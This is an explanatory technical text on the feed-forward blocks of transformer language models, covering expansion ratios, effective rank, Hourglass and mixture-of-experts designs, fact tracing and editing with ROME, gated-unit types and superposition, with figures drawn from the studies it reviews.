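A block with one matrix would compute g(Wh) and add the result directly to the stream. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every coordinate of that result would be zero or positive, whatever the weights. The block's mean output over many inputs would therefore point partly along (1, 1, …, 1). This would happen in every layer, so the mean outputs of different layers would partly align.

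How closely they line up depends only on the activation function. The cosine of the angle between two layers' means (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is

c = (average of g(z))² / average of g(z)²

where z is a standard normal variable. For ReLU the average is 0.40 and the average square is 0.5, so c = 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32. Everett measured 0.320. For GELU she predicted 0.187 and measured 0.188. With a second matrix after the activation function, the cosine was zero within measurement noise, because each layer's down-projection turns the shared component towards a different random direction.

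The difference grows with depth. Suppose each of 512 layers adds a mean vector of length 1. The sum has a length of about √512, or 23, if the directions are unrelated, but about 290 if every pair has a cosine of 0.32. In 512-layer networks with a stream 256 wide, the shared mean in the single-matrix design grew until one direction held essentially all of the vectors' squared length at the last layer, so different inputs had almost the same representation. With two matrices, one direction still held 70%, but the remainder was spread across many directions, and the effective rank stayed near half the width.

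It is less clear that this matters for training. Everett trained both designs to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With normalisation before each block, their best accuracies were within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000 layers, even though the single-matrix networks had started with vectors that occupied only about two directions. She notes that the task is easy. Language models are also much shallower than 512 layers. Over Ministral's 34 layers, the two sums in the example above would be about 6 and 20.

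### How much of the width do trained models use?

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models from scratch, with gated blocks and expansion ratios from 1 to 8. In each layer, they collected the wide vectors of a batch of tokens just before the down-projection and calculated how much the vectors varied along each principal direction. This measurement describes how the wide vectors of many tokens differ from each other, unlike the rank of a Jacobian, which describes how the block reacts to small changes in one token's vector.

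They summarised the variation in two ways. Write pₖ for the share of the total variance that lies along direction k. Then

entropy-based rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pₖ²

The entropy-based rank and the participation ratio both equal n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions, but they treat directions with little variance differently. If one direction has half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the entropy-based rank is 20 and the participation ratio is 4. If 200 directions share the rest instead, the entropy-based rank rises to 28, while the participation ratio stays at 4 because it in effect counts only the dominant directions.

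For the model with 130 million parameters, whose stream is 768 wide, the counts were:

| Expansion ratio | Hidden width | Entropy-based rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 135 | 14 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 442 | 30 |
| 2.67 | 2,048 | 525 | 32 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 582 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,840 | 1,184 | 50 |
| 6 | 4,608 | 964 | 31 |
| 7 | 5,376 | 1,521 | 76 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 1,257 | 53 |

At a ratio of 4, the entropy-based rank is about a fifth of the hidden width and the participation ratio less than a hundredth.

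Jha and Reagen fitted a power law, rank ∝ m^β, where m is the hidden width, at model sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. For the entropy-based rank, β was between 0.87 and 1.07, so doubling the width roughly doubled the rank. For the participation ratio, β was between 0.41 and 0.60, so doubling the width multiplied the ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5. By these measures, extra width mostly adds directions along which the vectors vary little.

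The second set of exponents is uncertain, because their confidence intervals (0.45 ± 0.78, 0.60 ± 0.41 and 0.41 ± 0.67) all include 1. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of dominant directions grows in proportion to the width. Comparing the two measures within each model is more convincing, and the gap between them does seem to widen. At a ratio of 1, the entropy-based rank was about 10 times the participation ratio at all three sizes, and at a ratio of 8 it was 21 to 24 times as large.

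That does not necessarily make the extra width wasteful. A hidden unit that responds only to a rare surname contributes very little variance, but the model needs it whenever the surname appears. Jha and Reagen cite work that found critical information in the small singular values of trained transformers. They conclude that returns diminish beyond a ratio of somewhere between about 2.67 and 4, but their data fit this poorly because the index that combines the two counts was highest at a ratio of 7 or 8 for every model size.

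A model can also fail to use the width it has. With normalisation placed after each block in the 250-million-parameter model, training broke down at ratios of 2.67 and 4. Nearly all of the variance fell on one or two directions, and perplexity rose above 1,400, compared with 27 at a ratio of 1. Normalising the feed-forward weights fixed this, giving a perplexity of 28.9 at a ratio of 1, 25.1 at 2.67 and 24.3 at 4. Most of the improvement came from widening to 2.67, but the wider models also had more parameters, so we can't tell how much of it was due to shape and how much to size.

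### Other shapes for the same number of parameters

The ratio varies a lot between models. Jha and Reagen list 4 for GPT-2, 2.67 for LLaMA (4 reduced by a third, the cut Shazeer made to accommodate the gate), and about 2.4 to 5.8 within the Qwen family. Ministral 3 8B has 3.5 and Gemma 3 1B has 6. If one ratio were much better than the others, model builders would probably have converged on it by now.

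*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss over a wide range, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (Liao, Yi et al., 2026) tested widening ratios below 4 in a conventional model with 403 million parameters. These variants performed about as well as the model with a ratio of 4, but took 3 to 12% more computation to train.

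The ratio doesn't have to be the same in every layer. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed the feed-forward block from some layers and widened it in the others to keep the total parameter count the same. Their smallest model had 12 layers and a ratio of 3.5. Keeping the blocks in only the middle eight layers raised the ratio there to about 5.25.

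In models trained from scratch, concentrating the width in the middle 70% of layers raised the average score on a set of language tasks above that of uniform models. The gain was 3.8% with 12 layers (285 million parameters), and 1.8% and 3.4% with 24 and 40 layers (570 million parameters each). In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, the gain was 1.3%, compared with 0.7% when the width was concentrated in the first 70% of layers and 0.5% in the last 70%. These gains are small, and the middle position wasn't the best at every size. It is more surprising that 12 of the 40 layers could do without a feed-forward block without lowering the average score.

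But when Ikeda and colleagues kept the blocks in only 10 to 30% of layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text got worse by 2 to 19%. In the most extreme 12-layer version, a single block had all the width, at a ratio of about 42. They suggest that the model then has too few successive nonlinear steps, however wide each one is.

### Narrowing instead of widening

Liao and colleagues instead built blocks that are narrower in the middle than the stream. Their Hourglass Transformer replaces each wide feed-forward block with K narrow ones in sequence. Each narrow block projects the vector from width d to a smaller width, applies SwiGLU, projects back to d, and adds the result to the stream before the next block starts.

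There was reason to expect this to fail, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that narrowing blocks did worse than widening ones in language models, as Liao and colleagues note. Theoretical results were more encouraging. Even networks with a single hidden unit per block can approximate a very broad class of functions if they have skip connections and enough depth. But these results don't show whether training would find a good solution at a practical depth.

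The cleanest test used models with 113 million parameters, all with 12 layers, a stream 768 wide and identical attention blocks. The conventional model had one block of 3,072 hidden units per layer and reached a validation perplexity of 43.19. The four hourglass models had between five blocks of 614 units and ten blocks of 307, and reached perplexities between 42.16 and 42.61, which is 1 to 2% better. Narrowing clearly did no harm, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because Liao and colleagues used the same random seed throughout.

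The number of hidden units per layer is practically the same in all five models, about 3,072. The hourglass design puts them one group after another instead of side by side. Two further sets of runs in the same work, which varied the number of blocks and their width separately in a stream 1,032 wide, suggest that the number of units matters far more than their arrangement:

| Hidden units per layer | Blocks 418 wide: perplexity | Four blocks: perplexity |
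|---|---|---|
| About 415 | 1 block: 40.15 | 103 wide: 39.74 |
| 836 | 2 blocks: 37.63 | 209 wide: 38.08 |
| 2,508 | 6 blocks: 34.05 | 627 wide: 33.75 |
| 3,344 | 8 blocks: 32.83 | 836 wide: 32.79 |

Models in the same row have almost the same number of parameters, and their perplexities differ by at most about 1%. Using eight times as many hidden units lowers perplexity by about 18%.

A block with 384 hidden units in a stream of 768 dimensions has a Jacobian of rank 384 at most, so at least half of the directions never affect its output. But eight such blocks can each respond to different directions, and the stream adds up their results. So a transformer can work well without full rank in any single block, though it apparently needs a large number of hidden units in total.

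The larger Hourglass models change several other things at once.

| | Conventional, 906M | Hourglass, 906M | Conventional, 3B | Hourglass, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model width | 1,536 | 2,496 | 3,072 | 3,696 |
| Layers | 24 | 12 | 28 | 18 |
| Feed-forward blocks per layer | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Hidden width of each block | 6,144 | 2,016 | 8,192 | 2,944 |
| Hidden units per layer ÷ model width | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
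| Total width of the attention heads | 1,536 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Validation perplexity | 26.00 | 26.06 | 16.80 | 16.93 |
| Average accuracy on tasks | 50.3% | 50.5% | 62.6% | 62.8% |

The Hourglass model has a wider stream and far fewer layers than the comparison model, and the combined width of its attention heads no longer equals the width of the stream. Its feed-forward blocks have more nonlinear steps in succession, with 48 compared to 24 in the smaller pair of models. At 8 billion parameters, the Hourglass model had 22 layers, a perplexity of 13.31 and an accuracy of 70.6%, while the comparison model had 32 layers, a perplexity of 13.37 and an accuracy of 70.1%.

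From these three pairs, Liao and colleagues estimate that the Hourglass design needs 8.7% less training computation to reach the same accuracy. For each design, they fitted a line to three points of accuracy against the logarithm of computation. At the two smaller sizes, the Hourglass models used 2.4% and 3.7% less computation per training step. The rest of the estimate comes from converting accuracy differences of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points into computation, and single training runs are weak evidence for differences that small. The two designs have nearly the same perplexity.

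Part of the benefit may come from the wider stream. In a 403-million-parameter experiment with the unembedding frozen, a conventional model with a stream of 1,408 and a ratio of 1.5 did better than one with a stream of 1,024 and a ratio of 4. An Hourglass model with a stream of 1,952 did best. Its narrow blocks free up parameters for the wider stream. They also seem to compensate for having fewer layers, since a conventional 906-million-parameter model with only 12 layers had a perplexity of 26.85, about 3% worse than either model of that size in the table.

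The largest practical gain comes mainly from having half as many layers, not from the shape of the feed-forward block. Fewer layers mean fewer sets of keys and values to store, so the 906-million-parameter Hourglass model produced tokens 1.93 times as fast with a text of 64,000 tokens in memory. Liao and colleagues trained these models on about 20 tokens per parameter (160 billion tokens for the largest), and they leave open whether the results hold for training runs of trillions of tokens.

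### Widening without using every unit

If the number of hidden units is what counts, the obvious next step is to add many more. In a dense model, every extra unit adds computation for every token. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this by sending each token through only a few of their small feed-forward blocks, called experts.

A small matrix called the router chooses the experts. It computes a score for each one from the token's vector. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

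FF(h) = r₁(h) FF₁(h) + r₂(h) FF₂(h) + … + r_E(h) FF_E(h)

Here E is the number of experts, and the weight rₑ(h) is zero for every expert that the router didn't select. If we stack all the experts' up-projections into one tall matrix and join their down-projections into one wide matrix, the layer becomes a very large feed-forward block in which most hidden units are off for any given token. ReLU also switches units off, but only after the program has computed their inputs. The router selects experts before that computation, so the program can skip the unused ones entirely.

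DeepSeek-V3 is older than today's leading open models, but its sizes are public. According to its technical report, most of its layers have 256 experts that the router chooses from and one more that processes every token. Each expert has 2,048 hidden units, and the router picks eight experts per token. With a model width of 7,168, the expansion ratios are:

| | Hidden units | Ratio to model width |
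|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2,048 | 0.29 |
| Active for one token (8 + 1 experts) | 18,432 | 2.6 |
| All 257 experts | 526,336 | 73 |

Each expert is narrower than the stream, like an hourglass block, but the chosen experts run in parallel. The active ratio of 2.6 is close to that of the original LLaMA. For each token, the layer is therefore about as wide as an ordinary dense layer and uses about as much computation.

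The total ratio of 73 is harder to explain by rank. The Jacobian for a given token depends only on the units that are active for it, so the other 507,904 hidden units do not help preserve that token's directions. They take up memory, about 44 million parameters per expert, and are useful only if different tokens need different units. That depends on what individual units respond to and what they write to the residual stream.

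## What do the units of the wide layer compute?

A feed-forward block's output is the sum of its hidden units' output vectors, each weighted by the unit's activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) interprets this sum as a memory in which each unit's input vector is a key and its output vector is a value. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention. When the text so far contains the pattern a key matches, the unit adds its value to the residual stream.

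Older networks with an explicit memory look up stored vectors in almost the same way, but they pass the scores through a softmax. This makes the weights sum to one, so raising one entry's weight lowers the others. The units of a feed-forward block have no such constraint, and many contribute at once. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activated 10 to 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer.

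The same sum describes a block with random weights, so we can't tell from it whether trained keys match patterns that people would recognise.

### What makes a unit respond?

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and ReLU units, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 10 units at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each unit, they searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

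The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings. A unit in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A unit in layer 16 responded to sentences about television shows that shared no particular wording. Up to layer 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. From layer 10 on, more of them concerned meaning.

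In a second test, which didn't depend on human judgement, Geva and colleagues removed the last word from the top 50 examples for each of 1,600 units and measured how much the unit's activation changed. Activations changed less in the upper layers, as one would expect if the units there depend less on exact wording.

Still, the examples that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual sample of everything that activates it. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older Google model. Annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most, and repeated this for the same neurons with four datasets. A neuron's apparent meaning could depend on the dataset, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called an interpretability illusion.

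### What does a unit add?

A unit's value has as many dimensions as the stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding shows which words' scores the unit directly raises, as it did for whole blocks in the "cat" and "dog" example.

In their first study, Geva and colleagues took the highest-scoring word for each unit's value and compared it with the word that actually followed the unit's top example. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the rate for a random guess (0.0004%) but leaves more than 96% of the units unexplained. In one of the best cases, a unit in layer 15 responded to phrases like "owing in large", and the top word for its value, "part", was the correct next word in 92% of its top 50 examples.

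Predicting one exact word may be too strict a test. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether a value's highest-scoring words belong together. The researchers sampled 10 units per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2, 280 in total. Annotators saw the 30 highest-scoring words for each unit and looked for patterns shared by at least four of those words. The annotators did the same for random vectors and for the summed output of whole blocks.

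| Top-scoring words that fit a pattern | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single units | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The first and last rows leave out patterns that consist only of punctuation and very common words. One GPT-2 unit favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another favoured "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

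The random vectors are an important control because people find patterns in noise. The annotation of keys in the first study had no such control. The rate for random vectors was about two fifths of the rate for real units. That is still a large difference, and in GPT-2 it was larger still for patterns of meaning, at 24.9% for real units and 4% for random vectors.

The last row shows that adding up hundreds of units hides most of the groups. Similarly, the first study found that in at least 68% of texts, the top word for a block's output wasn't the top word for any single unit in the block.

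Softmax probabilities depend on how words' scores compare, so a block can change the most probable word by lowering its score or raising another word's. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest contributions in a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 model whenever the top word changed. These contributions raised the score of a word that permanently took first place by 1.3 on average. The average change for a word that lost first place was 0.1, so it mostly fell behind because other words' scores rose. In the last few layers, however, some of the largest contributions sharply lowered the top word's score.

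All of this describes weights and correlations, but the 2022 study also included an intervention. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 units whose top words were harmless or polite, and held their activations at 3 for every input. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

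### Do feed-forward blocks store facts?

If one unit can complete "owing in large" with "part", perhaps others complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where this happens with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

- on the normal prompt, while recording every vector;
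- on the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually spoils the answer;
- with the noise again, but with one recorded vector put back in its place.

The rise in the correct answer's probability between the second and third runs measures how much that vector matters.

For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers turn a subject's name into information about the subject, and that attention heads in later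 layers copy what the prompt asks for to the last token.

To test this, they tried to overwrite facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the down-projection W as the memory. The key k is now the entire wide vector that the subject produces after the activation function, so it involves many hidden units at once. Meng and colleagues search for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", and then change W so that k produces v. If the other keys point equally in all directions, the smallest change that does this is

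W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

If W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), it leaves every vector unchanged. If k = (1, 1) should now produce v = (3, 1), the formula gives W′ the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). W′ turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and still leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to k, unchanged. But (1, 0) partly overlaps with k, so its output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). An edit can therefore affect other facts whose keys are similar. The actual method reduces this effect by using statistics on the keys that occur in Wikipedia text.

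Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false claims into GPT-2 XL, each in a fresh copy of the model. After nearly every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he invented the first vaccine.

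These results give less support to the stricter claim, made by Dai and colleagues in 2022, that two to five hidden units, which they called knowledge neurons, are enough to locate a fact. When Meng and colleagues used this method to edit GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

#### Can tracing predict where an edit will work?

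A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. If editing works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

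The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these variants, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore left to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

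Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Every block adds to the same stream, so a large enough addition from one block can outweigh several smaller ones from others. On this view, tracing shows where information about the subject is present during a run, and editing shows which layers can be changed to alter the answer. So they still accept the tracing result that feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token matter for recall.

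#### Is an edited fact still a fact?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the word "knowledge". A person who came to believe that Canada's capital is Rome would also believe that Rome is the capital of Canada, and a person who knows that dentists treat toothaches knows that they treat tooth pain. ROME's edits failed both kinds of test, reversing a statement and substituting a synonym. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that reversing a statement requires a separate edit. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Yao and colleagues, in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rephrased prompts but only 50% of questions about an edit's consequences. For example, if an edit changes the university someone attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city from Dublin to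 Boston.

Niu and colleagues then applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word like "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. In BERT, one unit in layer 10 stood out for "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 for "these" and "those". Switching these units off shifted the probabilities, but such edits rarely changed which word the model preferred. If the same search finds units for plural determiners as readily as for capital cities, it isn't specific to facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but don't amount to knowledge.

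Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Across the experiments, the edits change how a model continues certain phrasings but transfer poorly to what follows logically from them.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing result in a newer model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has gated units. The gap between feed-forward and attention effects is largest in layers 3 to 10. In a toy model with two layers, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also finds a larger effect for the first feed-forward block than for the second. Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers therefore seem to help recall facts about a subject. There is much weaker evidence that a fact is stored in a single layer or a handful of units.

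### Units that strengthen a signal and units that erase it

The annotation studies looked at keys and values separately. Comparing a unit's key with its value shows what the unit does to the signal that activates it. The unit adds more of what it detected if the two vectors point the same way, and removes some of it if they point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this kind of deletion.

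*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) makes this comparison for every hidden unit in 12 models with gated blocks, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A gated unit has more cases than a unit with one input vector because it has two, its gate row and its up row. Gerstner and Schütze count two vectors as aligned if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

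| Output vector compared with the up row | Also aligned with the gate row | Not aligned with the gate row |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not aligned | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional depletion unit in two dimensions might have the gate row (1, 0), the up row (0, 1) and the output vector (0, −0.5). For the stream vector (2, 1), ignoring normalisation, the gate is SiLU(2) = 1.76 and the content is 1. The unit adds (0, −0.88), and the stream becomes (2, 0.12). For (2, −1), the content is negative, and the stream becomes (2, −0.12). The unit removes most of the second coordinate, whatever its sign, when the first is clearly positive. For (−2, 1), the gate is only −0.24, and the second coordinate barely changes.

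In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all units have an output vector aligned with at least one of their input vectors, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. This is far more than chance would produce, because two random vectors of 4,096 numbers have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. More than 80% of these aligned units are conditional enrichment units.

In all 12 models, the typical cosine between up row and output vector is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones, so the models mostly strengthen signals first and weaken them later. Older models without gates may differ. Gerstner and Schütze note that in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2, the erasing units are mostly in the earlier layers. Voita and colleagues found units in early layers of OPT, a ReLU model from Meta, that respond to one particular token and make that token less likely.

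Gerstner and Schütze also studied individual units in OLMo 7B, an open model. A conditional enrichment unit in layer 28 promotes "well" and responds most strongly after "Oh", where "well" is a likely next word. Its gate row and up row are nearly perpendicular, but both are similar to the direction for "well". For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A unit with two such rows has a strong positive activation only when the input's dot products with both rows are positive. In two dimensions, this happens in a quarter of the plane, while the dot product with a single row is positive in half of it. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it may be one reason why most gated units have nearly perpendicular input rows.

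A depletion unit in layer 31 was harder to interpret. Its weights suggest that it removes "again", and it often responds where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may keep the model from predicting "again" in place of a similar word. But where "again" was a plausible next word and the signal for it was still weak, the gate took one of SiLU's small negative values, which reversed the sign of the unit's output and made it strengthen "again". So the weights alone don't show what a unit does in every context, and treating SiLU as a smooth ReLU can hide part of the mechanism.

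The many enrichment units in the early and middle layers fit the tracing results. A unit that detects "Ireland" and adds "Dublin" would have similar but not identical input and output vectors, and would supply information about the subject that later heads could copy. Gerstner and Schütze present this as a hypothesis, because they didn't switch any of these units off to see whether recall got worse. They also chose examples that were easy to read, all from the last few layers.

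### Why one unit can have several meanings

Researchers have long looked for meaning in single units. In work from 2015 and 2016, they found that some units in recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line (reviewed by Barez and colleagues).

The activation function gives some reason to expect units that each represent a single property. It acts on each coordinate of the wide layer separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis that the residual stream lacks. A property represented by its own unit can push that unit past its threshold without affecting the others, whereas a property spread over many units depends on all of their thresholds.

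But this is only a convenience, and training doesn't require it. Suppose a block has to pass on two properties, A and B, which are either absent (0) or present (1). The simplest solution gives each its own ReLU unit. Another solution uses these two units:

u₁ = ReLU(A + B),  u₂ = ReLU(A − B)

If only A is present, both units output 1. If only B is present, u₁ outputs 1 and u₂ outputs 0. The down-projection can recover A as u₂ and B as u₁ − u₂, so the block's output is exactly the same as if A and B had separate units. The output is wrong only if A and B occur together. If they never do, both solutions have the same training loss, even though u₁ responds to two unrelated things.

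A unit like u₁, which responds to several unrelated properties of the input, is called polysemantic. Annotators in the first study found an average of 3.6 patterns per unit, which suggests that polysemantic units are common, although some of those patterns overlap in meaning.

Geva and colleagues published all 25 top examples for one unit, in layer 5 of the Wikipedia model. Of these, 21 end in "press", but the word's meaning varies between pressing a button in a video game, journalists and a wrestling move. One example is about news without containing the word, and two end in "switched". This unit is only mildly polysemantic, since most of its examples share a spelling. The "again" unit in OLMo is more clearly polysemantic, because its strongest negative activations occur in texts with no obvious relation to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the stream sometimes points away from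 "again" for unrelated reasons, because a model has more concepts than dimensions and their directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it is the leading explanation for polysemantic units.

Researchers still disagree about how much this limits the study of single units. As its title indicates, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these units are almost as easy to interpret as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular method that replaces them with a larger set of learned units.

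## How can a narrow stream carry the output of so many wide layers?

In a 50-layer transformer with an expansion ratio of 4, the first half of the network contains 25 feed-forward blocks that write to the residual stream. Together they have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, and the blocks in the second half, which read from the stream, have just as many. Elhage and colleagues calculated this ratio in 2021 and expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret as a result. In Ministral 3 8B, the blocks in each half have about 60 times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions.

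A 4,096-dimensional stream has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the first layer alone has 14,336 units. The usual explanation is that the units' output directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular.

### How many directions fit?

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. On the standard account, each feature has its own direction in the stream, and the stream vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A later block reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream vector with that feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the result is exactly the feature's strength. If they overlap slightly, the result also includes a little of every other feature present. This unwanted signal is called interference. Superposition means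 storing more features than the stream has dimensions, which causes some interference.

Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Choosing directions at random is enough to prove this. The chance that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine above ε or below −ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Among n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so on average at most n² exp(−dε²/2) pairs overlap too much. If n is smaller than exp(dε²/4), that average is below one, so at least one choice of n directions has no such pair. For d = 4,096 this gives:

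| Largest cosine allowed | Number of directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 600 million billion |

The typical overlap is much smaller, at 1/√d, or 1/64. Training can't improve on this much by rearranging the directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a 1974 result that the largest overlap among n directions is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), which is about 1/√d when n is much larger than d.

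### Why only a few features can be active at once

Suppose a block reads one feature while k others are present at strength 1. Each of the others adds an error of about 1/64 to the reading, with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √k/64. With 40 other features, that is about 0.1. The reading is then roughly 1 ± 0.1 if the feature is present and 0 ± 0.1 if it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two cases.

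The separation breaks down when more features are active. The table assumes a model with 487,424 features, one for each of Ministral's hidden units, and noise that follows a bell curve.

| Other features active | Typical noise | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 335 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 27,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 149,000 |

So a stream can have directions for an enormous number of features, but only if most of them are absent from any given token.

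The stream can't keep the output of every hidden unit separately readable, which would have been the simplest answer to the capacity problem. If a tenth of Ministral's units were active, with equal strengths and random output directions, the noise would be 3.4 times as large as the signal. A tenth is the low end of the range in Geva and colleagues' Wikipedia model. Whatever the stream carries in superposition must therefore be sparser than the activity of single units. It could be properties that many units represent together.

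### What small networks learn to do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training actually finds such arrangements. They trained very small networks to squeeze n features into d dimensions and then recover them:

h = W x  (n numbers → d numbers)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)  (d numbers → n numbers)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers declared more important. Because the data are artificial, we know exactly what the features are, which nobody knows for a language model.

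With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were present. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

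A network that stores two features in one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. For x = (0.8, 0), the network computes h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which matches x. For x = (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. ReLU removes negative interference without distorting the active feature, as long as the two features don't occur together.

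If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, this solution has an average loss of p²/3. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05 the losses are 0.0008 and 0.0160, so storing only one feature has about 19 times the loss of sharing the dimension. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, and above that storing only one feature is better. At p = 1 the losses are 0.33 for sharing and 0.08 for storing one. Elhage and colleagues also found sudden switches of this kind in trained networks as they varied the features' sparsity and relative importance.

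In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups. Some were opposite pairs, which fit two features into one dimension. Others were triangles (three features in two dimensions), pentagons (five in two) or tetrahedra (four in three). Such groups can occupy perpendicular subspaces, so that a feature interferes only with the others in its group. The researchers suspected that at least some of this geometry was specific to their toy model.

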